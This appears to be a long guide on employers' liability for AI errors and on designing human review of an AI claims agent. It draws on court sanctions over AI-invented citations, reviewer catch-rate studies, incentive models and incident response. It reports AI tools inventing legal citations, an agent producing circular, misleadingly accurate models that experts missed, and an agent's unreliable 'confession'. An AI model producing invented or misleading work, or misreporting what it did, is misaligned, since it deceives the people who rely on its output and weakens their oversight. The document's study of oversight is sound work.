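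The state versions differ on when a supervisor is responsible for someone else's violation. In California and Illinois, a supervisor who did not order or approve the violation is responsible only if they knew about it in time to limit the damage and failed to act. In New York, a supervisor who should have known in time and failed to act is also responsible, and the rule also binds the firm. In all three states, supervisors can breach their own duty to supervise without knowing about the violation.

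### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The worldwide total had tripled in less than ten months, from about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

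Of the US entries, 885 involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve a lawyer. Vaquill counted 14 entries involving lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. Many of these ended in a warning. The median amount recorded in the database is $3,000, counting both fines and awards of legal fees.

These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more closely.

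### *Hill v. Workday*

In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California fined a managing partner $1,001 over a document he had neither written nor read. Anthony Hill, Workday's former in-house lawyer, had accused the company of race and disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*. His case is separate from *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns the company's hiring software.

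In July 2025, an associate at Hill's law firm filed a letter about an evidence dispute. The letter cited a nonexistent case and misdescribed a real one. An earlier order, *Hill v. Workday* (2025), records that the associate had used CoCounsel, an AI research tool from Thomson Reuters, for the first time. She had asked a paralegal to review the citations and had not read the false one herself. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026), Thomson Reuters said it found no evidence that its tools had generated the citation. The court never established where the citation came from.

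The firm's owner, Lenden Webb, appeared on the letter as one of Hill's lawyers. Webb admitted he had not read it, checked it or supervised the use of the tool. He trusted the associate, whom he had trained and worked with for seven years. He had read Thomson Reuters' disclaimer about accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could invent cases.

Judge Peter Kang wrote that a supervisor must at least read and understand everything the firm files and make sure the citations are accurate. Kang required Webb to pay the fine personally, complete four hours of training and circulate the order to every lawyer and paralegal in the firm. California lawyers generally have to report sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which may explain the fine's unusual amount.

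By then, Webb's firm had adopted citation-checking software, started weekly training sessions and sent ten staff to a legal technology conference. Kang gave Webb credit for these steps but was concerned that he had not described any new procedure for checking the briefs filed under his own name.

### *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*

In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), the court penalised an associate, a supervisor and their law firm. The firm represented an architect who was sued by the owners of a house in Suffolk County, New York, that had collapsed during building work. In November 2025, the firm filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, contained an invented quotation and relied on two real cases that did not support its argument.

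The associate who wrote it had joined the bar 14 months earlier. She had copied much of it from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated case, although the judge in that case had already criticised the original for citing nonexistent cases. She denied using AI. Judge Linda Kevins doubted the denial but held that it made no difference whether the associate had used AI, because she had not verified the citations.

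The supervisor, Thomas Fleming, said nothing in his review suggested a problem. He also told the court that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although he thought the firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw, a legal database. Kevins held that Fleming could not properly supervise the use of a tool he did not know how to use. The firm's handbook had rules on AI, but they did not cover copying from someone else's AI-assisted brief. Fleming conceded this might be a gap.

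After the other side exposed the errors, the associate wrote to the court, and Fleming and another senior colleague revised the letter. It apologised for "citation inaccuracies" and asked for a chance to submit new papers, but did not admit that any cases were nonexistent. Kevins found that Fleming and the firm had failed in their duty to supervise both the brief and the letter.

The associate and Fleming each had to pay $1,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the firm had to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Kevins also struck out the brief, which left the architect without a written answer to the owners' motion.

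### *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*

In January 2025, a jury awarded $24 million to two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment. *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), a ruling of the Circuit Court of Cook County, describes how the authority's lawyers then challenged the verdict. Their firm, Goldberg Segalla, has about 440 lawyers.

A partner at the firm used ChatGPT to help draft the motion and cited a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*, on the trial's main evidence dispute. The partner knew that ChatGPT could invent things but expected colleagues to review the draft. Larry Mason, the lead lawyer, checked it for typos and factual accuracy but did not read the cases it cited. His colleagues sent finished documents to his assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

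Goldberg Segalla banned unapproved AI use in July 2023. Five days before it filed the motion, it replaced the ban with a rule requiring lawyers to meticulously review AI output. Even so, no one looked up *Mack* before filing.

On May 20, the children's lawyer pointed out that the case did not seem to exist. In June, the firm dismissed the partner and apologised for one improper citation. On July 17, Mason told the court three times that only one case was at issue. The children's lawyer then identified 14 misrepresented authorities in the motion, and more in two earlier filings. Judge Thomas Cushing considered the failure to recheck the work more serious than the original mistake.

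Cushing ordered Mason to pay the opposing law firm $10,000 and Mason's firm to pay it $49,500. The total covers the 59.5 hours the children's lawyer spent on the matter, at $1,000 an hour. Cushing also struck two sections of the motion, so the housing authority lost its argument that the damages were excessive.

The partner who had used ChatGPT paid no fine in this case, because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signs a document. Cushing also thought a fine was unnecessary as a deterrent, because the partner had lost their job and faced wide press coverage.

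The $49,500 award is a weak precedent for making firms pay. Illinois appellate courts disagree about whether firms are liable under the signature rule, and Cushing did not have to settle the question because Goldberg Segalla had accepted responsibility.

### What the courts looked for

The judges in *Hill* and *Cassata* both drew on *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), in which a federal court in Oklahoma found 28 false or misleading citations across 11 filings. That court considered whether the lawyers had verified every authority and promptly disclosed and corrected the errors, and whether supervisors and firms had adequate safeguards. These and other rulings suggest that an employer should be able to show four things.

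The first expectation is an AI policy that covers how people actually work. The *Mattox* court treated the lack of a policy as evidence against a firm. One of the firms involved had no rules on AI for cases it referred to outside lawyers. But a policy is not enough. Letts, in *AI will hallucinate*, describes how Sullivan & Cromwell had policies, training and oversight but still apologised to a court in April 2026 for AI-invented citations.

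Firms should also have a working check before they file anything. The judges differed on how much of it a supervisor must do personally. Kang expected supervisors to read every filing and check its citations. Cushing accepted that Mason could not realistically check more than 50 cases, but held that he should at least have read a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute. Cushing's approach is more practical for a large team, because supervisors can spend their time where an error would matter most.

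Supervisors also have to respond to earlier warnings about an employee. LexBlog describes *Billips v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal case in Mississippi in which two partners knew that an associate had misused AI before. The court disqualified all three lawyers, including a partner who had not drafted, reviewed or signed the document. The associate had recently attended a course on AI, but the partners could not assume that it had solved the problem.

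Finally, courts expect prompt and complete disclosure. In *Nguy v. Jabil Inc* (2026), from the same federal district as *Hill*, a judge declined to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly invented citation. The lawyer had promptly corrected the brief and said her firm had acted to prevent a repeat, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke professional rules, but the one who took responsibility, even though they received the brief at the last minute, was not fined (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

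NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that an appeals court imposed a $5,000 sanction on a New York lawyer who kept citing fake cases after a warning. The court was unimpressed by the argument that 90% of the citations were accurate.

### When the firm was penalised and when only individuals were

A court can penalize a firm's partners without penalizing the firm. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow filed two motions with five false or unsupported citations. The judge reprimanded three of its lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities, but did not sanction the firm. One of the three was a practice group leader who had not checked the citations.

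*When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025) points out that Butler Snow already had written AI policies and an AI committee. According to the firm's own court filing, after the errors came to light it checked filings back to April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them for further errors. Legal AI Governance attributes the firm's escape to its existing policy and its cooperation. Goldberg Segalla also had a policy but apparently failed to recheck even the motion in question, so Butler Snow's response probably mattered more than its policy.

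| Case | Individuals | Firm | What counted for or against the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hill* | Managing partner fined $1,001 | No separate penalty | Its owner accepted responsibility and paid personally |
| *Cassata* | Associate and supervisor fined $1,000 each | $8,000 | Inadequate supervision and an incomplete admission |
| *Jordan* | Signing lawyer ordered to pay $10,000 | $49,500 | It did not recheck the motion, and it accepted responsibility |
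| *Billips* | Three lawyers disqualified | Audit of its work | Partners knew of the associate's earlier misuse |
| *Johnson* | Three lawyers reprimanded and disqualified | None | Existing policy and a wide review of past filings |

A firm's liability can also depend on which kind of document contained the error, because that can determine the legal basis for the sanction. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The bankruptcy courts have the same rule, which Gordon Rees quoted in its response to the judge in the Alabama bankruptcy case. But Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, such as those in *Hill* and *Johnson*. The judges in those cases relied on other powers, which do not automatically make the firm responsible.

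*Johnson* does not guarantee leniency for other employers. In March 2026, a court in the same federal district disqualified both a lawyer and his firm in *Rivera v. Triad Properties* and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026).

### How far this applies to other employers

These sanctions enforce duties to the court and are not damages for negligence. A judge can fine a lawyer for a false citation that misled nobody, but a customer suing the insurer for negligence must prove that carelessness caused a loss. The amounts are also a poor guide to what an ordinary employer might owe, because Webb's $1,001 was meant to deter and the payments in *Jordan* reflected the cost of uncovering the errors.

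Lawyers also vouch personally for what they sign and can lose their licence. Neither is true of most claims handlers. The closest parallels are in finance, where US broker-dealers must designate qualified supervisors and British regulators can act against individual senior managers.

Citations are easier to check than most of what agents produce. A lawyer can usually find out in a minute whether a case exists, although checking what it decided takes longer. The insurer's reviewers need about 6.2 minutes to check a claim, and two careful reviewers might still disagree about what a policy clause means. A court would therefore find it harder to call a reviewer careless for missing an error.

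Kang's standard would also be impractical for the insurer. Repeating every check on 400 drafts a day would take the head of claims another 41 hours daily. Cushing's approach fits better, because the head of claims could concentrate on large refusals and on clauses the agent has not applied before.

The courts' reasoning about care is still relevant because Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", which resembles the test for negligence. A customer's lawyer could use *Cassata* to argue that a head of claims who has never used the agent cannot supervise people who do. If the insurer found last year's policy wording in one refusal but did not check others for it, the lawyer could compare that with Goldberg Segalla's failure to recheck its motion. Neither ruling would bind a court deciding a negligence claim, but both show that a judge may look beyond the employee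 who made the mistake.

The insurer is also less likely than a law firm to hear about its errors from outsiders. The opposing lawyers exposed the false citations in *Cassata* and *Jordan* because they had the training and motive to check. A customer whose claim the insurer denies may have neither, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that the insurer's reviewers are catching the agent's mistakes.

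## Planning human checks that catch an agent's errors

If complaints don't reveal how many wrong drafts get past the insurer's reviewers, the insurer has to measure the catch rate, which is the share of an agent's errors that a human reviewer finds. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors is a real safeguard, but one who catches 10% adds little protection. Many firms depend on human review without knowing its catch rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output.

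### What reviewers catch in experiments

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they did not fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

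Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often too general to help. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants who examined risks specific to the task fixed 26 of 40 defects, and the rest fixed 2 of 31.

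Professionals working in their own field can also miss serious errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of a large technology company an agent and asked them to predict which workers would leave a firm, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to construct a stand-in for the missing record from certain columns and then predict it from the same columns, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it, including four with relevant expertise.

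The same people then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Seventy per cent noticed that it wrongly excluded people who had not adopted the software under study, but nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation when the figures showed almost no correlation. To find that error, they had to compare the text with the numbers, much as the insurer's reviewers have to compare a letter with the policy wording.

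Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited it removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. A clinician who treated the patient may spot such errors from memory, but the insurer's reviewers never saw the kitchen. *For the record* also warns that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

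An employer can't assume that its own checks will catch errors at one of these rates. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Even within the programming experiment, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task.

### Calling the agent an "AI employee"

What a firm calls its agent may affect how well people check its work. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 857 returned for the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers told some that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, and the rest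 that it was a human employee named Alex.

Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work caught about 41% of the errors. A difference appeared only among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts, who were 23% of those recruited. These managers caught about 16% fewer errors under the "AI employee" label than under the "AI tool" label. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports the same figure from the July version of the paper.

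Some summaries describe this result inaccurately. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* calls it a 16% drop in "monitoring intensity", but the drop was in the F1 score, not in time or effort. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a manager flagged with the share of flags that were correct. It fell by 0.07 from 0.44. The share of errors flagged fell from 37% to about 30%. Boston Consulting Group's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that 18% fewer errors were found, without saying that the effect was confined to a subgroup. Three of the four researchers on the March draft work for the firm's research institute.

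A subgroup result is weaker evidence than a result for the whole sample. If the 23% share also held among the 813 managers, only about 60 in the subgroup saw each label, so a few unusually careless people could shift the average. The label's effect on the F1 score differed by 0.084 between the subgroup and the other managers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.16.

Researchers who compare enough subgroups will also find some differences by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose this comparison in advance.

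Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to firms. Firms that list agents on their organization charts tend to be larger and keener on AI, so something other than the listing might explain why the label mattered there. The researchers tested whether company size, being in the technology industry or managers' daily AI use produced the same pattern, and none did.

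Within the subgroup, managers who saw the "AI employee" label also assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They were 22 points more likely to ask for another reviewer, even though they could lose part of their reward if the request was unnecessary. This evidence is fairly weak, but it is reason enough for an employer to call its agent a tool and leave it off the organisation chart, since the employer loses almost nothing by doing so.

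### Why a rational worker may check too little

Reviewers may also check too little because thorough checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The worker chooses the probability of delegating and how much effort to put into checking. Workers differ in how well they find the AI's errors and how efficiently they do the task themselves.

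If the worker succeeds by hand with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a, the overall probability of success is:

p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The first term covers tasks done by hand, the second covers tasks the AI gets right, and the last covers AI errors that the worker catches and corrects. The catch rate, φ(s), rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less.

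The worker gains b_W if the work succeeds, loses ℓ_W if it fails, and bears the cost of the work either way. If p is the probability of success, the expected value to the worker is b_W × p − ℓ_W × (1 − p) − cost. The expected value to the firm has the same form, but the firm's gains and losses are usually larger, and it bears only a fraction, ξ, of the worker's cost.

In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, the firm gains 14 or loses 12, and ξ is 0.3. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Checking at full effort reduces the worker's payoff by 1, and using the AI is free. The table applies these settings to a worker of moderate efficiency (β = 0.5, so doing or redoing a task reduces the payoff by 2.5) who is poor at finding errors (α = 0.15).

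| Worker's choice | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check at full effort | 71% | 2.7 | 6.1 |

The worker does best by delegating without checking, which is the worst outcome for the firm. This is because the worker bears the whole burden of checking but gets only part of the benefit, not because the worker is biased or mistaken about the AI. A worker who is good at finding errors (α = 1) does check, but only enough to catch 58% of them, while the firm would prefer 67%.

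Better AI can widen this gap. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. In this model too, if the AI succeeds 96% of the time, as the insurer's agent does, even the worker who is good at finding errors stops checking because there is so rarely anything to find. The firm would still want that worker to catch about 55% of the errors.

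The firm can reward checks that it can observe. For the worker in the table, a bonus of 0.4 for a full check would raise the value of checking from 2.7 to just over 3.1, slightly more than the value of not checking. After paying the bonus, the firm would get 5.7 instead of 4.9. It would do better still if this worker did the task by hand.

Huang and colleagues also apply their formulas to real data from a clinician who read chest X-rays. Across 38 cases, the clinician matched expert labels on all 14 conditions 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone did so 36.8% of the time. The clinician took about a third less time with AI help. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A firm could estimate a catch rate from its own records in the same way, but this example does not establish that the clinician chose to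 check less for the reasons in the model.

The agent fills the queue of the insurer's reviewers, so they can't choose whether to delegate, but they can choose how carefully to read. If the insurer praises them for clearing the queue and rarely finds out which approvals were wrong, they have the same incentives as the worker in the table.

### Checking every claim or only the costly ones

The insurer also has to decide which drafts to check. Using the same invented figures, 16 of each day's 400 drafts are wrong, and together they cost €8,000 if nobody catches them.

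Checking every draft takes 40 hours of staff time a day, at about 6 minutes a draft, and costs €1,600 at €40 an hour. If reviewers prevent 70% of the loss from errors, they save €5,600 a day, a net gain of €4,000.

If a fifth of the claims carry 80% of the expected loss, checking only those 80 claims takes 8 hours and costs €320. At the same 70% catch rate, reviewers save €4,480 of the €6,400 expected loss on those claims, a net gain of €4,160. Checking the other 320 claims would cost €1,280 and save only €1,120.

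A difference of €160 a day is too small to decide the matter, but the gap grows if reviewers catch fewer errors.

| Catch rate | Net daily gain from checking all 400 | Net daily gain from checking the costliest 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €4,000 | €4,160 |
| 50% | €2,400 | €2,880 |
| 40% | €1,600 | €2,240 |

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when they check every draft. If reading 400 drafts a day tires them and lowers their catch rate to 50%, while those who read 80 still catch 70%, checking everything would save €2,400 a day after review costs, compared with €4,160 for selective checking. The tired reviewers would prevent €3,200 of the €6,400 at stake in the large claims, compared with €4,480 under selective checking. Total losses from uncaught errors would therefore be higher with full checking, at €4,000 a day instead of €3,520.

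This works only if the insurer can identify the costly claims in advance. It should select them by the amount the customer claimed, not by the figure in the agent's draft. Otherwise, a €20,000 claim that the agent misread as €200 would go unchecked.

### What selective checking gives up

The selective plan leaves 320 claims a day unchecked. If the agent's 4% error rate is the same for all claims, about 13 of those 320 are wrong, with an average loss of €125 each. Over 250 working days, that adds up to about 3,200 uncorrected errors and €400,000 in losses.

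Many of those errors may hurt the customers who can least afford them. Losing €125 can matter more to a poor family than losing €2,000 to a wealthy one, but every euro counts equally in the calculation. At a 70% catch rate, checking every claim is better if customers bear all the loss on small claims and the insurer values each euro of that loss at more than about €1.14 of reviewers' pay. Selective checking may also amount to discrimination if small claims come mainly from a protected group and the insurer can't justify treating small claims differently.

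The law also limits the plan. If no one reads a refusal before it is sent, the decision is fully automated, which the GDPR allows only in narrow circumstances. The insurer's policy also requires a handler to approve every refusal and reduced payment, whatever the amount.

A better plan is to check the 80 largest claims, every small claim that the agent proposes to refuse or reduce, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose that the agent proposes to refuse or reduce 60 small claims a day, that these account for half of the €1,600 loss on small claims, and that reviewers sample 20 of the remaining 260. They then read 160 drafts in 16 hours, at a cost of €640. At a 70% catch rate, they save €4,480 on the large claims and €560 on the small refusals and reductions. The net gain is €4,400, more than under either of the other plans, even if reviewers find no errors in the random sample.

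The sample is mainly meant to reveal repeated mistakes. If the agent starts misreading a clause that affects 5% of the unread claims, and reviewers recognise the mistake 70% of the time, each sampled draft has a 3.5% chance of exposing it. Checking 20 drafts a day gives about a 51% chance of exposing it on the first day and about a 97% chance within five days.

The insurer may eventually want to stop checking some kinds of claim. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests that if skipping review is acceptable below an error rate of *q*, the firm should first complete about 3/*q* audits of that kind of task without finding an error. For an acceptable rate of 1%, that means 300 clean audits. The count should restart after a change of model.

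### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Reviewers can't report the errors they miss, so the insurer should add drafts it knows are wrong to their queue and count how many of those drafts they reject. The software has to stop these drafts from reaching a customer even if a reviewer approves them.

A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 86%. If the whole team catches 140 out of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. At four planted drafts a day, the insurer would have 200 after 50 working days, for about €16 a day in reviewers' time. Pooling the results also avoids ranking individual reviewers, which would add to their strain.

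*Counting the Bandages* warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how often checkers catch errors, so the insurer should plant copies of mistakes the agent has actually made, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions.

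Litvak's result also suggests that an automated second check can be useful if it runs on a different model from the agent, though Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time. Asking the agent to check itself is less promising. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two participants relied on agents to check their own or each other's work, and neither participant found the flaw in their model.

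Reviewers should see their results soon after each test. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also suggests that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it supports planting a few errors every day rather than a large batch once a quarter.

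### Time, authority and a named owner

At 6 minutes a draft, a reviewer can check at most 50 drafts within the five-hour daily limit, so the 160 drafts need four reviewers. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The extra time may not have caused the better results, since finding and fixing a defect takes time. But if the team's catch rate is low, the insurer should test whether it rises when reviewers have ten minutes per draft.

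Showing reviewers the supporting documents next to every draft, not only next to large refusals, is more promising than locking the approve button for 6 minutes, because a reviewer can wait without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing output alone.

However, showing more information on the screen doesn't guarantee better checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Before paying for such a display, the insurer should compare how many errors its checkers catch with and without it.

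Reviewers who have the authority to reject a draft may still avoid doing so if it leaves them worse off. In the model, a worker who catches an error has to redo the task, which makes catching it less attractive. The insurer can reduce this problem by passing rejected drafts to another handler or by counting correction time separately from the reviewer's daily quota. It should also count how many correct drafts reviewers reject, as in the training exercises.

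Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for it, and setting minimum review standards for high-stakes decisions. At the insurer, the owner is Maria Keller, the person named in its AI policy. She needs the power to slow the queue, add reviewers or withdraw the agent's permissions, because it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a catch rate she can't improve.

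The insurer should decide in advance when Keller must use that power. It might require her to halve the daily number of drafts if the team catches fewer than 60% of planted errors over 50 working days, and to stop the agent from drafting refusals if the rate is still below 60% after another 50. Profit is a poor guide for setting the threshold, because checking the 80 costliest claims pays for itself at a catch rate of only 5% (€320 out of €6,400).

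## Responding to an error and treating the employee fairly

If reviewers catch 70% of an agent's errors, some wrong decisions will still reach customers, and the insurer will sooner or later find one. Suppose a customer disputes a refusal, and the handler who reopens the file sees that the agent relied on last year's policy wording. The agent has drafted 3,600 decisions in the nine working days since its last software update, and nobody knows how many of them used the old wording.

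### From stopping the agent to finding the cause

Maria Keller, who owns the agent, must first stop it. She withdraws its access to the claims system, because closing the window may leave scheduled jobs running. If she is sure that only the policy search is faulty, the agent can keep telling customers whether their documents have arrived. Otherwise she turns everything off and the handlers work by hand. She does not delete or reinstall the agent, because that could destroy the evidence.

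The insurer then copies the handler's instruction, the agent's standing instructions, the model version, each tool call and its result, the draft, any edits, and the record of who approved the draft and when. It also saves the permissions, staff rules and training records as they stood that day. It asks the vendor in writing to keep its own records, since some companies delete them after 30 days. The agent's account of what went wrong cannot replace the logs, as the PocketOS "confession" showed.

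The employer should first help anyone the error has put in danger. If a letter wrongly says that wiring is safe, the employer should phone the recipient within the hour, whereas an underpayment can wait until the next day. An insurer that has wrongly refused claims should also look for affected customers itself, because many will have believed the refusal. In England, under section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. But many liability policies forbid admitting fault without the underwriter's consent, so the insurer should check its own policy before writing to customers.

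Several notification deadlines may already be running.

| Whom to notify | When | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (EU and UK) | The agent lost, altered or disclosed personal data, unless this is unlikely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
| The people whose data it was | The risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| Financial regulator (EU) | The error is a major technology incident under the Digital Operational Resilience Act | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
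| Workplace safety regulator | Someone died or suffered a serious injury because of the work | Usually at once |
| The firm's own underwriter | The error could lead to a claim | As the policy requires |
| Vendor | The contract requires it, or the vendor must fix the fault | As the contract requires |

The wrong refusals are probably not a data breach, because nobody lost or leaked anything. If the agent had emailed a customer's medical report to a plumber, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach would apply. UK financial firms must also tell their regulators about anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know, which could include 3,600 doubtful decisions.

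The insurer has time to establish the cause only after that. The handler's oversight explains why the last check failed, but not why the search returned an old document, why the screen did not show the document's date or why nine days passed before anyone noticed. If the vendor's update removed a date filter, the remedy is to restore the filter and test the agent on closed claims before restarting it, because a warning to the handler would not fix the fault.

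### When nobody can tell who approved what

If the logs record which policy wording the agent opened for each draft, the insurer can search for the drafts where it opened the old wording. Suppose it finds 150 files. At 6.2 minutes each, rechecking them takes 15.5 hours and costs €620. Without those logs, the insurer has to recheck all 3,600 files, which takes 372 hours and costs €14,880. Customers with valid claims have to wait while it does this.

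The later steps are also harder if the agent worked under the handler's login, because an entry such as "approved, 14:12" might record either one's decision. The insurer then can't tell whether the handler typed the wrong date of loss or the agent searched for the wrong year, so it doesn't know what to fix. It also can't show the vendor that the software was at fault, or show a court that a person read the letter.

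Disciplining the handler on the basis of that entry would be unfair, because the handler has no way to disprove it. Giving each agent a separate identity, as IMDA recommends, would avoid most of these problems, provided the insurer also records who approves each draft.

### When discipline is fair

In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, says she would treat AI as an ordinary work tool when judging whether an employer may discipline someone over an AI error. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee who knew the policy and had the training pasted an invented fact into a client's document without reviewing it. She distinguishes this from the case of an employee who followed the policy, used judgement and double-checked, but still got something wrong.

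Lapointe's test, as reported, does not mention time, the factor that matters most at the insurer. With time added, the employer has four questions to answer: whether the employee knew of a clear rule, whether the employer had trained them to follow it, whether they had time to follow it, and whether they used their judgement. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the employer should normally correct its own arrangements before it considers a warning. The exception is conduct that anyone would know was wrong, such as inventing a record of a check.

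Accident investigators can test the answers by asking whether a similarly qualified colleague might have made the same mistake in the same circumstances, as the psychologist James Reason recommends in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The insurer can run this test because it already plants wrong drafts in the queue. If five of its nine reviewers approve a copy of the faulty refusal under the same time pressure, the handler made an ordinary mistake.

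The legal force of the four questions depends on where the employee works. Most US employees work "at will", so the employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason. Union contracts usually require just cause, and arbitrators commonly assess this by asking whether the employee had notice of the rule, the investigation was fair and the penalty was proportionate.

In Britain, an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, tribunals use the *Burchell* test for misconduct. The employer must have genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, and dismissal must have been within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. An insurer that never asked how many drafts the handler had that day would struggle to show that its investigation was reasonable.

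A single mistake can still justify dismissal in some jobs. In *Taylor v Alidair* (1978), the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a pilot after one bad landing because the possible consequences of a lapse were grave. A nurse who gives a dose from an agent's care plan without checking it may be in a similar position. Few claims handlers are in that position, and even a pilot's employer has to look at what caused the lapse.

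German law also normally requires employees to do their work in person, which raises the question of whether work done with an AI agent counts. Hogan Lovells' *Arbeitsrechtliche Aspekte beim Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* favours judging this by how much the employee does and how intensively. On that view, a handler who edits a draft has done the work, but may not have if they approve a hundred drafts without reading them.

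The employer must also consider how discipline affects reporting. The insurer asks its handlers to report wrong drafts on the same day, and they will stop doing so if a report leads to a warning. European aviation law deals with this problem through "just culture". Under Regulation 376/2014, staff should not face punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. The insurer could adopt the same rule and treat concealment as more serious than the original mistake.

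### What tribunals have decided so far

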